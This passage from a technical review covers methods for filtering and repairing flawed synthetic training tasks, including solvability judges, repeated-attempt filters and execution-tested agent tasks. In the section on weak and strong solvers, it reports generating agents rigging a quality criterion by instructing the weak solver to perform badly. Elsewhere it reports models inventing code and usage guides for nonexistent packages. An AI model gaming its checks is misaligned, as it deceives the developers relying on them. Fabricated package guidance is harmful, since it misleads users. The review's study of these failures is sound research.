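In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted contradictions in much harder problems. Their dataset, UnsolvableQA, includes mathematics problems based on the AIME competition. A DeepSeek reasoning model first solved a sound problem, then planned a contradiction by either adding a conflicting condition or changing a step of the solution to break a mathematical rule. A model then wrote a new problem based on that plan.

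DeepSeek-R1 then judged each new problem without help. If it didn't find the contradiction, it got the plan and judged the problem again. This second round keeps problems whose contradictions are too subtle for the model to find alone. But telling a judge what is supposed to be wrong could also lead it to report a contradiction that isn't there. The researchers checked the final test problems by hand, which guards against this for the test set.

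The dataset also contains puzzles that a program can prove solvable or unsolvable. For the game of combining numbers to make 24, the program tries every possible expression. For mazes, it searches every route after an obstacle has blocked a point that all solutions pass through.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro recognised at least 77% of the unsolvable puzzles of every type. But of the 47 contradictory AIME problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 recognised 40%, Gemini 3 Pro 21%, and GPT-5.1 with a low reasoning setting 42%. With so few problems, the differences between models are uncertain, but all three missed more than half. Peng, Chen and colleagues built the dataset mainly to train models to recognise such problems.

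One example shows why these contradictions are hard to find. Let *N* be the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1, and let *Q* and *R* be the quotient and remainder when *N* is divided by 1,000. The problem states that *N* and *Q* + *R* have the same remainder when divided by 7, and asks for *Q* + *R*. The number is 5694, so *Q* is 5, *R* is 694 and their sum is 699. But when divided by 7, 5694 leaves a remainder of 3 and 699 leaves a remainder of 6. Nothing in the wording looks wrong, so one has to solve the problem to find the contradiction.

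### Requests for things that don't exist

Even a careful reader cannot see some flaws, because the instruction refers to something outside itself. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 flawed programming requests and 91 similar ones that were possible. Many of the flawed requests asked for things that no program can do, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named software packages that nobody had published.

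Seventeen open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters received these requests. The models wrote code with no basis in reality for 54% of the flawed requests and refused 31%. They responded reasonably to the remaining 15%, for example by correcting a misspelled name. Only one of the 1,547 responses to the possible requests was a wrongful refusal.

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities and conflicting requirements. The failure rate fell from 84% for the smallest group to 32% for the largest. For plausible but nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. The models caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time, but invented details for a correctly spelled fictional JavaScript package 94% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, supplied installation commands and a usage guide for one fictional package.

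These requests test models as solvers rather than judges, and models might do better if asked directly whether a package exists. Wording mattered. Models failed on 64% of requests for an example for internal documentation, but on 43% of those from someone who said they were learning the language. In 19% of the failures, the model warned that something might be wrong and then wrote the code anyway.

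A solver's answer is therefore weak evidence that an instruction is sound. If a developer uses the answer for supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to invent packages just as confidently. A program that checks every package name against the public registry is a better filter for this kind of flaw than a judge, and Dasu and colleagues recommend this check whatever the size of the model. But it only establishes that the name exists, and the package may not do what the instruction requires.

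### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws make it easy to measure a judge, but the result depends on how the researchers planted them. The annotators of *ConInstruct* removed ambiguous cases, such as a request for 150 to 200 words that must also be "brief", because "brief" has no definite limit. That is sensible for a test with clear answers, but generators produce many such borderline instructions. The UTU Team, for example, found one in its own data that asked for a very short response with four sections.

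In *ConInstruct*, the conflicting constraint is always at the end, which could also help the judge find it. But when a model combines two programming problems, the conflict can be spread over the whole description, as in the earlier task of rotating a list by a fixed number of steps while keeping certain sums below a threshold.

DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that natural flaws can be considerably harder to detect than planted ones. It scored 91.5 on planted conflicts in writing tasks. On ValiMath, its results with a single prompt would give an F1 score of about 70 if half the questions were flawed. The comparison is imperfect because ValiMath covers mathematics rather than writing, and its selection favoured questions that confuse models.

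Planted flaws aren't always easier to detect, as the AIME problems show. The amount of work needed to expose a flaw seems to matter most. It's easy to see that five sentences are fewer than ten, but finding the contradiction about 5694 takes several steps of number theory. A developer who wants to know how well a judge will perform should therefore have experts label a sample of the actual generated data, including some instructions that the judge rejected.

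### Contradictory premises in formal proofs

Some tasks are solvable even though they contain a contradiction. In Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, contradictory premises make a theorem easy to prove. Suppose a theorem assumes that a whole number *x* is both even and odd, and concludes that *x* is 17. No number is both even and odd, so the premises can't hold while the conclusion fails. The theorem is therefore valid, and it would also be valid if it concluded that *x* is 18.

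"Find *x*" would be unsolvable under the same premises, because there is no number to find. A solvability judge designed for such questions would be wrong to reject the theorem, since a solver can prove it in a few lines and Lean will accept the proof.

A theorem with contradictory premises may still be worth removing, because a student rewarded for proving it practises finding contradictions in the premises rather than the mathematics the theorem appears to be about. A filter should treat this as a question of usefulness and test it separately, by having a solver try to derive a contradiction from the premises alone. If Lean accepts the derivation, the premises conflict. If the solver fails, the premises may be consistent, or the contradiction may just be hard to find.

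### Repairing instructions instead of dropping them

A developer can also ask a model to fix a flagged instruction. Ding and colleagues produced the more solvable questions for training their generators this way. They prompted a model to write a detailed solution, use it to check whether the question was solvable, and change the question if necessary.

One question asks how many of the 10 survivors in an emergency room are children, if 4 are men and there are three times as many women as men. That would require 12 women, more than the total number of survivors. The repaired version has as many women as men, which leaves 2 children. Another question asks how many sides a regular polygon has, and the repair adds that each interior angle is 120 degrees, so the answer is 6.

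These repairs invent facts, which would be a serious mistake with a real user's request because the user may have meant something else. A generated question has no user, so any change that leaves it sound and useful is acceptable.

Repairing flagged instructions is especially attractive when the judge rejects many sound ones. In the worked example, the judge flagged 160 flawed instructions and 240 sound ones. If a model rewrites all 400, fixing 80% of the flawed ones and spoiling 5% of the sound ones, 84 of the 1,000 instructions (8.4%) end up flawed, including the 40 that the judge missed. Dropping the flagged instructions instead reduces the flawed share to 6.7% but leaves only 600 instructions.

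The outcome depends on the model that rewrites the instructions. If it spoiled 25% of the sound instructions, the flawed share would be 13.2%. Ding and colleagues compared three models for rewriting, again using GPT-4o to judge the results. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct's rewrites made questions less solvable, possibly because the model was bad at following the detailed prompt. Ding and colleagues still used it as the solvability judge in their filter.

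## Checks by solving: agreement among answers and success rates

A judge that reads an instruction can easily miss a flaw that only becomes clear from trying to solve it. Developers can instead have a solver attempt the instruction several times and use the results, rather than anyone's opinion of the wording, to decide whether to keep it. These checks are simplest for tasks with short answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

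### Three ways to use repeated attempts

The common filters all start by having a solver attempt the instruction *K* times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A program then extracts the final answers *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>K</sub>* and groups equal ones together.

Self-consistency filtering finds the most common answer and calculates its share of the attempts:

$$s = \max_a \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a]$$

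The term in the sum is 1 if attempt *j* gave the answer *a* and 0 otherwise. The filter keeps the instruction if *s* reaches a threshold, such as one half. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) applied this rule to problems a model had generated for its own training. The rule doesn't need a stored answer, and the most common answer can become the reference answer.

Yu and colleagues' answer-consistency filter keeps a question only if the most common answer among the fresh attempts matches the generator's own. The generator's answer adds information because the generator has access to how it built the problem. For example, it can choose the roots 2 and 5 and multiply out (*x* − 2)(*x* − 5) to get *x*² − 7*x* + 10 = 0, whereas a solver has to work backwards from the equation.

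A pass-rate filter compares each attempt at an instruction with the stored answer and keeps the instruction if the share of matches lies between two limits. The lower limit is meant to remove tasks that are impossible or have wrong answer keys, and the upper limit removes tasks too easy to teach the student anything.

Yu and colleagues applied two of these filters to the same 5,000 questions. Self-consistency with a threshold of one half kept 4,034 and answer-consistency kept 2,926, and the student did better with either filter than without one. When the generator had to write its answer without reasoning first, answer-consistency kept only 646. Most of the others probably had a wrong answer key rather than a flawed question, since self-consistency kept 3,369 of them. A developer could replace these answer keys instead of discarding the questions.

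### Sixteen answers to five questions

The invented example below shows what each filter detects. A solver attempts each question 16 times. The self-consistency filter keeps a question if at least half of the answers agree, and the pass-rate filter keeps it if the pass rate is between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Question | Stored answer | Answers from 16 attempts | Self-consistency | Answer-consistency | Pass-rate band |
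|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a right triangle with legs 3 and 4 | 6 | 6 (16 times) | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| The same question with a wrong answer key | 12 | 6 (15), 12 (1) | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Area of a right triangle with legs 3 and 4 and perimeter 15 | 6 | 6 (7), no such triangle (5), 8.44 (4) | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| A hard but sound problem about digits | 699 | 699 (7), 694 (5), 5694 (4) | Drop | Keep | Keep |
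| Area of a triangle with two sides of 3 and 4 | 6 | 6 (14), not enough information (2) | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Seven of the attempts at the contradictory triangle problem ignore the perimeter, and five notice the contradiction. The other four use the perimeter and the leg of 3 but ignore the leg of 4, which gives an area of about 8.44.

The digit problem is sound, but its answers also split 7, 5 and 4, so no rule that only counts answers can tell the two questions apart. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) also requires the most common answer to lead the runner-up by a set ratio. This removes questions whose majority answer could easily change in a new set of attempts, but it would still treat these two questions alike. The text of the attempts is more informative than the counts, because five attempts explain why the triangle is impossible.

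The last question leaves out the angle between the two sides, so the area could be anything up to 6. Fourteen attempts assume a right angle, as the generator did. This question is the only one in the table that all three filters keep.

Solvers do fill gaps like this. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gives examples of reasoning models that invented an assumption and answered, while models without a reasoning stage asked for the missing information. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, includes flawed problems from rejected submissions. It describes persuasive solutions to inconsistent or underspecified problems as a common failure at that level.

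### Sound tasks that look impossible

A filter that drops unsolved tasks also drops some that are merely hard. Suppose a solver has a probability *p* of succeeding at a sound task on each attempt. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, it fails all *k* with probability

$$(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 16, this is 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or about 0.44. A filter that requires at least one success would therefore discard 44% of such tasks. The table gives the share discarded for other values.

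| Chance of success per attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 3% | Almost none |
| 5% | 81% | 44% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 96% | 85% | 37% |

A lower limit of 0.1 is stricter still, because it also excludes tasks with one success in 16, a pass rate of 0.06. At *p* = 0.05, the chance of exactly one success is about 37%, so the band would discard 81% of these tasks in total.

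More attempts reduce the loss but require more compute. Bringing the loss at *p* = 0.05 below 5% takes 59 attempts. In *ScaleDiff*, Pei, Pan and colleagues (2025) considered repeated attempts too inefficient for measuring difficulty and left checking solvability to future work. They instead removed problems for which their base model already gave the same answer as a stronger teacher. This removes easy problems but keeps every flawed problem on which the two models disagree.

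A stronger solver also reduces the loss. *X-Coder* (2026) used several models to look for unsolvable tasks in a set of generated programming problems. DeepSeek's R1-0528 passed fewer than 20% of the tests on 13.1% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 with high reasoning effort did so on only 3.1%. GPT-5 could therefore partly solve at least three quarters of the tasks that looked nearly impossible from R1's results.

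Self-consistency has a different problem with hard tasks. A solver that is right 5% of the time will almost never give the correct answer in half of its attempts. The filter will then drop the task or, if the wrong answers agree, keep it with a wrong reference answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 difficult science questions and found that majority voting hurt on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other.

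### Harder problems are less often valid

In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) studied how a problem's pass rate relates to its soundness. They started with 7,500 problems from the MATH training set. Google's Gemma-2-27B wrote variations, each with a solution, and the smaller Gemma-2-9B attempted every new problem 16 times. The researchers had already trained Gemma-2-9B on the original problems, and it was also the student model.

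They kept problems with a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.9 and scored their quality as 1 minus the pass rate, so harder problems scored higher. Each version of the procedure produced about 320,000 problems and 5 million attempts. Most problems were either never solved or always solved, and on average about 80,000 remained after filtering. The student then trained on its own successful attempts at these problems. Its accuracy on the MATH test rose from 38% to as much as 47%.

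Havrilla and colleagues estimated validity by having a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solve a sample of 1,000 problems. They labelled a problem valid if Gemini's final answer matched the generator's and invalid otherwise. Problems with lower pass rates were much less likely to be valid.

The label is imperfect because Gemini will get some hard problems wrong, which makes sound problems look invalid. A wrong stored answer both lowers the pass rate and causes a mismatch with Gemini, so part of the relationship between pass rate and the label is built in. The label also doesn't separate flawed questions from sound questions with wrong stored answers.

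One of the paper's examples of an invalid problem asks for a quadratic polynomial with real coefficients, a root of −2*i* and a constant term of 5. The question is sound, and its correct answer is (5/4)*x*² + 5, but the stored answer is *x*² + 9, which doesn't have that root. Two of the student's 16 attempts reached the same wrong answer as the generator, which was enough for the problem to pass the filter.

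In another example, the task is to find the lowest possible degree of *g*, where *f*, *g* and *h* are polynomials, *h* has degree 6, and 2*x*²*f*′(*x*) − 3*xg*(*x*) = *h*′(*x*). The correct answer is 0, because the term with *f* can supply the highest power. If *f*(*x*) = *x*⁴ and *g*(*x*) = 1, then *h*′(*x*) = 8*x*⁵ − 3*x*. The stored answer is 4, based on the mistaken assumption that the term with *g* must supply the highest power. Nine of the 16 attempts also gave 4, so this problem would pass self-consistency, answer-consistency and the pass-rate band despite its wrong answer.

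Training on the harder problems still helped. Havrilla and colleagues found that, with 32,768 examples in each set, a student trained on problems with an average pass rate of about 20% scored more than 2.5 percentage points higher on MATH than one trained on problems averaging about 80%. Selecting for both difficulty and a variety of skills gave 45.5%, close to the 47% from training on about 500,000 examples.

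Havrilla and colleagues conclude that the training tolerates a good deal of noise. But the problem sets differed in difficulty as well as validity, so the comparison doesn't show that the invalid problems themselves were useful. The valid problems in the harder sets may have helped more than the invalid ones hurt.

Invalid problems may do more damage when they become the starting point for new ones. In some versions of the procedure, the generator rewrote the highest-scoring problems from earlier rounds, and students trained on the results did worse than students trained on rewrites of only the original MATH problems. Havrilla and colleagues suspect that invalid problems produced more invalid problems. They also tried to identify invalid problems by the pass rates of their variations, but these rates were similar for valid and invalid problems.

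### Comparing a weak and a strong solver

If a strong solver can do a task and a weak solver can't, the task is probably possible and the weak solver can probably learn from it. Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta built a generation procedure around this comparison in *Autodata* (2026).

A main agent prompts a challenger model to write a question based on a source document. A strong solver and a weak solver both attempt the question, and a judge scores their answers. If the scores don't meet the criteria, the agent tells the challenger what went wrong and asks for a new question. For tasks with a definite answer, the criterion can be that the strong solver's most common answer is right and the weak solver's is wrong. For open-ended questions, the challenger also writes a rubric for grading the answers.

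Kulikov and colleagues first used this for questions about computer science papers. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions and judged the answers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B was the strong solver, and Qwen3.5-4B was both the weak solver and the student. Each solver made three attempts. The procedure accepted a question if the strong solver averaged at least 65%, the weak solver averaged below 50%, and the gap was at least 20 percentage points.

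On questions produced by ordinary prompting, the weak solver averaged 68%, barely below the strong solver's 70%. On accepted questions, the averages were 46% and 77%. An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average. Of the rejected rounds, 80% failed because the question was too easy and 13% because the strong solver couldn't answer it reliably. More than 10,000 papers yielded 2,800 accepted questions, of which 1,300 remained after a final quality check.

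Legal questions had the opposite problem. With ordinary prompting, the weak solver averaged 16% and the strong one 72%. Most of these questions would have met the numerical criteria, but the weak solver often scored zero on nearly every attempt, leaving too little variation in scores to be useful for reinforcement learning. A judge model therefore decided for each question whether the scores suited training. On the accepted questions, the weak solver averaged 28% with more varied scores, and the strong solver averaged 70%.

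The student then trained with reinforcement learning on equal numbers of questions from each source. The table gives its average scores in percent.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary prompting | Weak–strong procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, ordinary questions | 63.0 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| Computer science, accepted questions | 36.6 | 50.0 | 63.2 |
| PRBench-Legal, graded by GPT-5 | 28.0 | 37.7 | 44.1 |
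| Principia, mathematics and physics | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.5 |

On the legal test, the trained 4-billion-parameter student beat the untrained strong solver's score of 40.4%. The gain on Principia was small. These experiments compare the whole procedure with ordinary prompting, so some of the improvement could come from the judge's feedback and the repeated rewriting rather than the comparison of solvers.

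Comparing the weak and strong solvers can catch some flaws that agreement misses. If both solvers assume a right angle in the underspecified triangle, their scores are equal and the procedure drops the question as too easy. But if the weak solver points out the missing angle and the strong solver assumes a right angle, as the generator did, the question passes and the student learns to stop pointing out missing information.

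The criterion also rewards cheating. Kulikov and colleagues found the agents changing the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak, and partly fixed this by restricting what the agents could do. Some computer science questions also depended too heavily on specific experimental numbers from a paper instead of testing general reasoning.

### When models share a mistake

Agreement is weakest as evidence when the generator, solver and student are copies of one model, as they are at the start of *R-Zero*, the self-play method of Huang and colleagues. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to assess 200 R-Zero questions from each of five rounds. The share rated valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

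*R-Zero*'s filter made this worse. It kept questions whose most common answer made up between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers, and 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed were valid. A valid question was therefore only about 60% as likely to pass as an invalid one. This is consistent with the invented table, since an upper limit removes easy, sound questions. By the tenth round, the solver's most common answer was correct for 2% of the valid questions.

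A stricter agreement threshold doesn't remove mistakes that a model makes every time. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) generated video questions whose answers a program could compute, so the solver's most common answers could be checked. With a 4-billion-parameter solver, the most common of eight answers was wrong for 57% of the questions. For 21% of them, all eight attempts agreed on the same wrong answer.

Reasoning makes a model's errors fewer but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks with the reasoning mode on and off. He measured the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If *n* attempts are wrong and *n<sub>a</sub>* of them give the answer *a*, it is

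$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For the digit problem in the table, with wrong answers split 5 and 4, *C* is (20 + 12)/72, or 0.44. Reasoning raised the average *C* in all ten comparisons, including from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on MATH problems. It also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were correct, from 37% to 14%. With a reasoning solver, a filter therefore has fewer wrong answers to catch, but those answers agree with each other more often, so they look more like correct ones.

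Using models from different developers can help, because they don't make all the same mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing among 12 solutions that one model had written for each problem. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a vote among the solutions chose a correct one 37% of the time. Choosing the answer that a panel of different models agreed on raised this to 57%. On difficult science questions, the increase was only from 33% to 36%, which could be due to chance.

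Liu also derived the probability that all *M* models on a panel agree on one wrong answer:

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here *a* is the models' average accuracy, *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, and *s* is the probability that a model's wrong answer is the most tempting one. If three models are each right 70% of the time and choose the most tempting wrong answer in half of their errors, they all agree on it for 0.3% of questions when their errors are independent and 1.9% when the correlation is 0.5. Liu measured rates of 0% on AIME, 3% on the science questions and 14% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

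Other measurements also show that models' errors overlap considerably. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which tested models on questions about images, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. A panel of strong models may therefore be less independent than a panel of weak ones.

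Agreement among different models is more useful for finding wrong answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong option. In six of them, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, though. All 37 models got 160 questions wrong, and most of their keys were right. A developer could inspect only the keys of questions on which nearly all models choose the same supposedly wrong option.

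Most of these tests use sound questions, so they show whether a panel finds the right answer, not whether it notices a flaw. Models from several developers could all assume a right angle in the underspecified triangle. Li and colleagues therefore used labels from GPT-5.6-Sol to train the solver to return "INVALID" when it found a flaw while attempting a question. Their procedure drops a question if at least five of nine attempts return "INVALID", and penalises the generator for writing that question.

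With this check and a separate one against repetition, 94.5% to 97.5% of the generated questions were valid in rounds four to ten, compared with 49% for *R-Zero* in round ten. By round ten, the solver recognised 86% of invalid questions in a separate test with one attempt per question. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was 73%, so it must have failed to accept about 40% of the valid ones.

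## Checks by running the task, and audits of what passed them

An agent's attempt at a task usually ends in changes to a computer, such as new files, an edited database or a running service, rather than a short answer to compare. A program therefore has to check those changes to determine whether the agent succeeded. Developers can run the same program before training to find out whether the task works at all.

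### Parts that drift apart

Suppose an instruction asks an agent to count the lines marked "ERROR" in a log file and save the number. The task also needs a starting state (a computer with the log file on it) and a test that checks the saved number. Many tasks have a reference solution too, which is a stored program that completes the task. The task is flawed if these parts disagree, for example if the log file isn't in the folder given in the instruction.

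*FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such mismatches to models writing tasks in stages. Each part of a task depends on assumptions about the others, and a model can make different assumptions at each stage. For example, the solution may expect a column that the table doesn't have. The FACET procedure therefore builds the computer first and repairs it until it starts properly, so that a model can inspect the real files while it writes the instruction and the reference solution. The model writes the test only after a program has run the solution, with access to the state before and after the run.

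Shi and colleagues tested whether the order of writing matters by generating tasks from the same 100 starting points in three ways. When the model wrote the instruction, then the solution, then the test, 46 of the 99 tasks that reached validation worked. When it wrote the test before the solution, only 22 of 91 worked, and more than half of the failures were mismatches between the parts over what the task required. When it wrote everything in one response, 36 of 96 worked, with fewer such mismatches but more wrong files, table layouts and paths. The advantage of writing the solution before the test is unlikely to be due to chance, but the advantage over a single response could be.

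In the full run, 7,446 tasks reached validation and 2,856 (38%) worked the first time. For each failure, a model used the error log to identify the faulty part and repaired only that part, in up to five rounds. This fixed another 3,222 tasks, bringing the number of working tasks to 6,078.

A task can have all its parts and still not work. From 500 other starting points, a simplified version of the procedure produced 437 complete packages, of which only 78 worked. The full procedure produced 395, of which 350 worked. The simplified version's working tasks were also much easier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 81% of its attempts at them, compared with 25% of its attempts at the full procedure's tasks. Part of the difference probably comes from the full procedure's richer scenarios, but complicated tasks also have more parts that can be inconsistent with each other. A developer who discards every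 broken task without repairing any may therefore end up with mostly simple ones.

### From a description to a tested task

Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, describe a procedure with no reference solution. It generates tasks for agents that type commands into a terminal, and it has four stages:

1. A language model writes the instruction as a request to an assistant, based on a random combination of subject, complexity and setting. It also writes private notes with exact file contents, paths and expected results, which the agent never sees. For the log task, the notes might specify 37 error lines and an output file called "error_count.txt".
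2. The model writes tests for the starting state and a recipe for a container, an isolated computer system that a program can create and reset. A program builds the container and runs the tests. If they fail, the model gets the error output and tries again, and the program discards the task if it still fails after three rounds.
3. The model uses the notes to write the final tests. A program confirms that these fail on the untouched container, because otherwise an agent could earn the reward by doing nothing.
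4. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 attempts the task up to the final tests 16 times, issuing commands and reading their output. The task stays in the dataset if at least one attempt passes.

The last stage discarded about half of the candidates and left 3,255 tasks. Gandhi and colleagues describe the discarded tasks as underspecified or invalid, but some were probably sound but too hard for o3, for the reason given in the previous section. o3 solved about half of the remaining tasks in every one of its 16 attempts.

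The rule can also let underspecified tasks through. Suppose the log instruction doesn't name the output file, and o3 uses the expected name, "error_count.txt", one time in ten. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or 81%, so the rule would probably keep the flawed task.

Gandhi and colleagues trained three small models on the tasks with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 10.7% to 53.3% on unseen tasks generated by the same procedure, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on the human-written Terminal-Bench 2.0. A version of Qwen3-8B already trained on recorded terminal sessions improved from 1.1% to 6.7% on the same benchmark. The models clearly learned something from the generated tasks, but Gandhi and colleagues didn't compare these tasks with the discarded ones, so the results don't show how much the filter helped.

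### What a working reference solution proves

With a reference solution, a program can confirm that a task is possible without relying on a solver's luck. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, state the minimum condition formally. Their procedure, SynthAPI, generates apps such as an online shop, in which an agent uses tools to read and change a database. It accepts a task only if

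$$v(D_0) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad v(\operatorname{Exec}(\pi^*, D_0)) = 1$$

Here *D*<sub>0</sub> is the starting database, *π*\* is the reference solution, and Exec runs that solution on the database. The test *v* returns 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The test must therefore fail on the starting database and pass after the reference solution has run. Shi and colleagues use the same condition and also require that the computer starts and the solution runs without crashing.

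A reference solution that passes the test proves that some sequence of actions works, but not that the instruction contains enough information to find one. The model that writes SynthAPI's reference solution has access to the entire database, including internal identifiers, while the agent has to discover everything through its tools.

One of the paper's examples is the instruction "buy a red mug". SynthAPI first adds the data needed for the purchase, then adds unrelated records to make the task more realistic. Suppose those records include a second red mug, and the test accepts only the first. The reference solution can select the right mug by its identifier, so the task meets the formal condition, but an agent can only guess which one to buy.

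The condition also misses any mistake that the test and the solution share. If the model that wrote both for the log task counted warnings as errors, the solution would pass and an agent that counted correctly would fail.

For SynthAPI's training data, Szot and colleagues also gave another model, GLM-5.2, up to four attempts at each task and kept its first success as the answer for supervised fine-tuning. GLM-5.2 had the agent's tools but not the identifiers. This step was meant to collect training answers, but it also removed tasks that GLM-5.2 could not complete from the instruction alone in any of its attempts.

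All 6,078 tasks in *FACET* met the formal condition of having a working reference solution, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in only 21% of its runs, with one run per task. More than half of the failed runs missed only one or two checks, out of an average of about 23 per task. Shi and colleagues found that the agent had often done the main work but got a detail wrong, such as the value of a field. They attribute this to long instructions with many requirements. A check for something the instruction never mentioned would produce the same pattern, so telling the two causes apart requires comparing the failed checks with the instruction.

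Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-27B used 1,200 of the successful runs, so tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro couldn't solve had no influence on the student. The student's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 40.8% to 47.6%.

### Attempts that start from the instruction alone

*CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) requires both a working reference solution and successful independent attempts. Its tasks involve several services. An agent might have to book a flight and a hotel, then reserve a restaurant that suits the arrival time and the hotel's location. These tasks can also be inconsistent across services, since the booking service and the map service may list different addresses for the same hotel.

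The procedure first makes such records agree and then carries out a planned series of actions. The instruction is written afterwards, based on actions that have already worked. A model also writes rules for judging the result, and these are tested on negative cases that omit a required action or enter a wrong value.

Next, a program resets the services and repeats the reference actions, which must pass every rule. Five independent agents then attempt the task using only the instruction and the ordinary tools. Yu, Lan and colleagues keep the task if at least two of them succeed.

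Requiring a second success makes a task much less likely to pass because of a lucky guess. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right output file in the log task would succeed at least twice in five attempts only 8% of the time. But the stricter rule also discards more sound tasks. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has a 26% chance of at least two successes in five attempts, compared with a 97% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

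In a check of 100 finished tasks, every reference solution ran and passed. Tests on smaller groups found that omitting a required action prevented full marks, but reordering lookups didn't change the score when their order had no effect on the result. This matters because a test that requires the reference solution's exact steps would reject other correct solutions. Evidence that the instructions are clear comes from the independent attempts rather than these tests, and even then several agents can make the same unstated assumption.

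### Several gates at once

*Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts each task through five checks, called gates. An accepted task combines websites, local files and other services on a simulated personal computer. Six agents attempt each candidate task, three of them with a hint. The six come from a pool of 18, each a model paired with software that connects it to the computer.

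If a task fails a gate, the generator gets the evidence and revises the task. To measure what each gate contributes, Wang, Wu and colleagues also generated training data with one gate removed at a time and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on it with supervised learning. The last column shows the fine-tuned model's average score on four tests.

| Gate | Requirement | Revisions per task | Score without the gate |
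|---|---|---|---|
| Judge consistency | The test and two model judges agree on all six attempts | 1.09 | 22.6% |
| Initial unsatisfaction | The test fails on the starting state | 0.05 | 24.1% |
| Task difficulty | At least one of the three attempts without a hint fails | 0.39 | 26.4% |
| Counterfactual probe | A judge keeps its verdict after being told the opposite | 0.18 | 27.9% |
| Task solvability | At least one of the six attempts succeeds | 1.16 | 29.3% |

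The student scored 22.3% before training and 31.9% after training on data that passed all five gates. Without the judge consistency gate, almost all of the gain disappeared. Removing the solvability gate lowered the score by only 2.6 points, the smallest drop, even though that gate caused the most revisions. In this experiment, accurate grading seems to have mattered more than confirming that every task was solvable.

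The ranking is uncertain, though. One of the four tests consists of 33 tasks that had passed all five gates, and some of the largest losses occurred there. On the three outside benchmarks, the full procedure still had the highest average, at 35.3%, compared with 28.8% to 33.7% when a gate was missing. But it scored highest on only one of them, and removing the solvability gate raised the score on a test of web tasks from 38.5% to 44.9%.

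The solvability gate also counts successes with hints. For one accepted task, one of the three agents given a hint succeeded, and all three without a hint failed. A hint can supply the information that the instruction lacks, so this success is weak evidence that the instruction is complete. Wang, Wu and colleagues later tried 24 combinations of models and software, and each task was solved by at least one combination. This is stronger evidence, although more combinations also mean more chances to guess a missing detail.

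OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved about 60% of the 33 test tasks on its first attempt, but nine (27%) remained unsolved after eight attempts. Those nine may be flawed or very hard.

This much checking takes a lot of compute. For each of the 341 accepted tasks, the generator processed an average of 70 million tokens (pieces of text) as input and wrote 1.1 million. The acceptance rate was 53%.

### Tests that run, and tests that are right

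Other procedures are much cheaper. In *ScaleCUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated tasks for agents that operate desktop programs using the screen, mouse and keyboard. One model proposed a task and its test, a second checked both for ambiguity and errors, and a third tried the task in a live container. The average cost was $0.93 to $1.01 per accepted task, and the average time was under four minutes.

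With every component included, 94.5% of the generated tests could be run. This fell to 62.3% without the model that reviews the tests, 78.1% without the component that repairs faults, and 86.2% without a set of fixed rules. The procedure produced over 24,000 candidate tasks, of which nearly 3,000 passed every filter. If the reported cost applies to all the candidates, each task that passed cost about $8.

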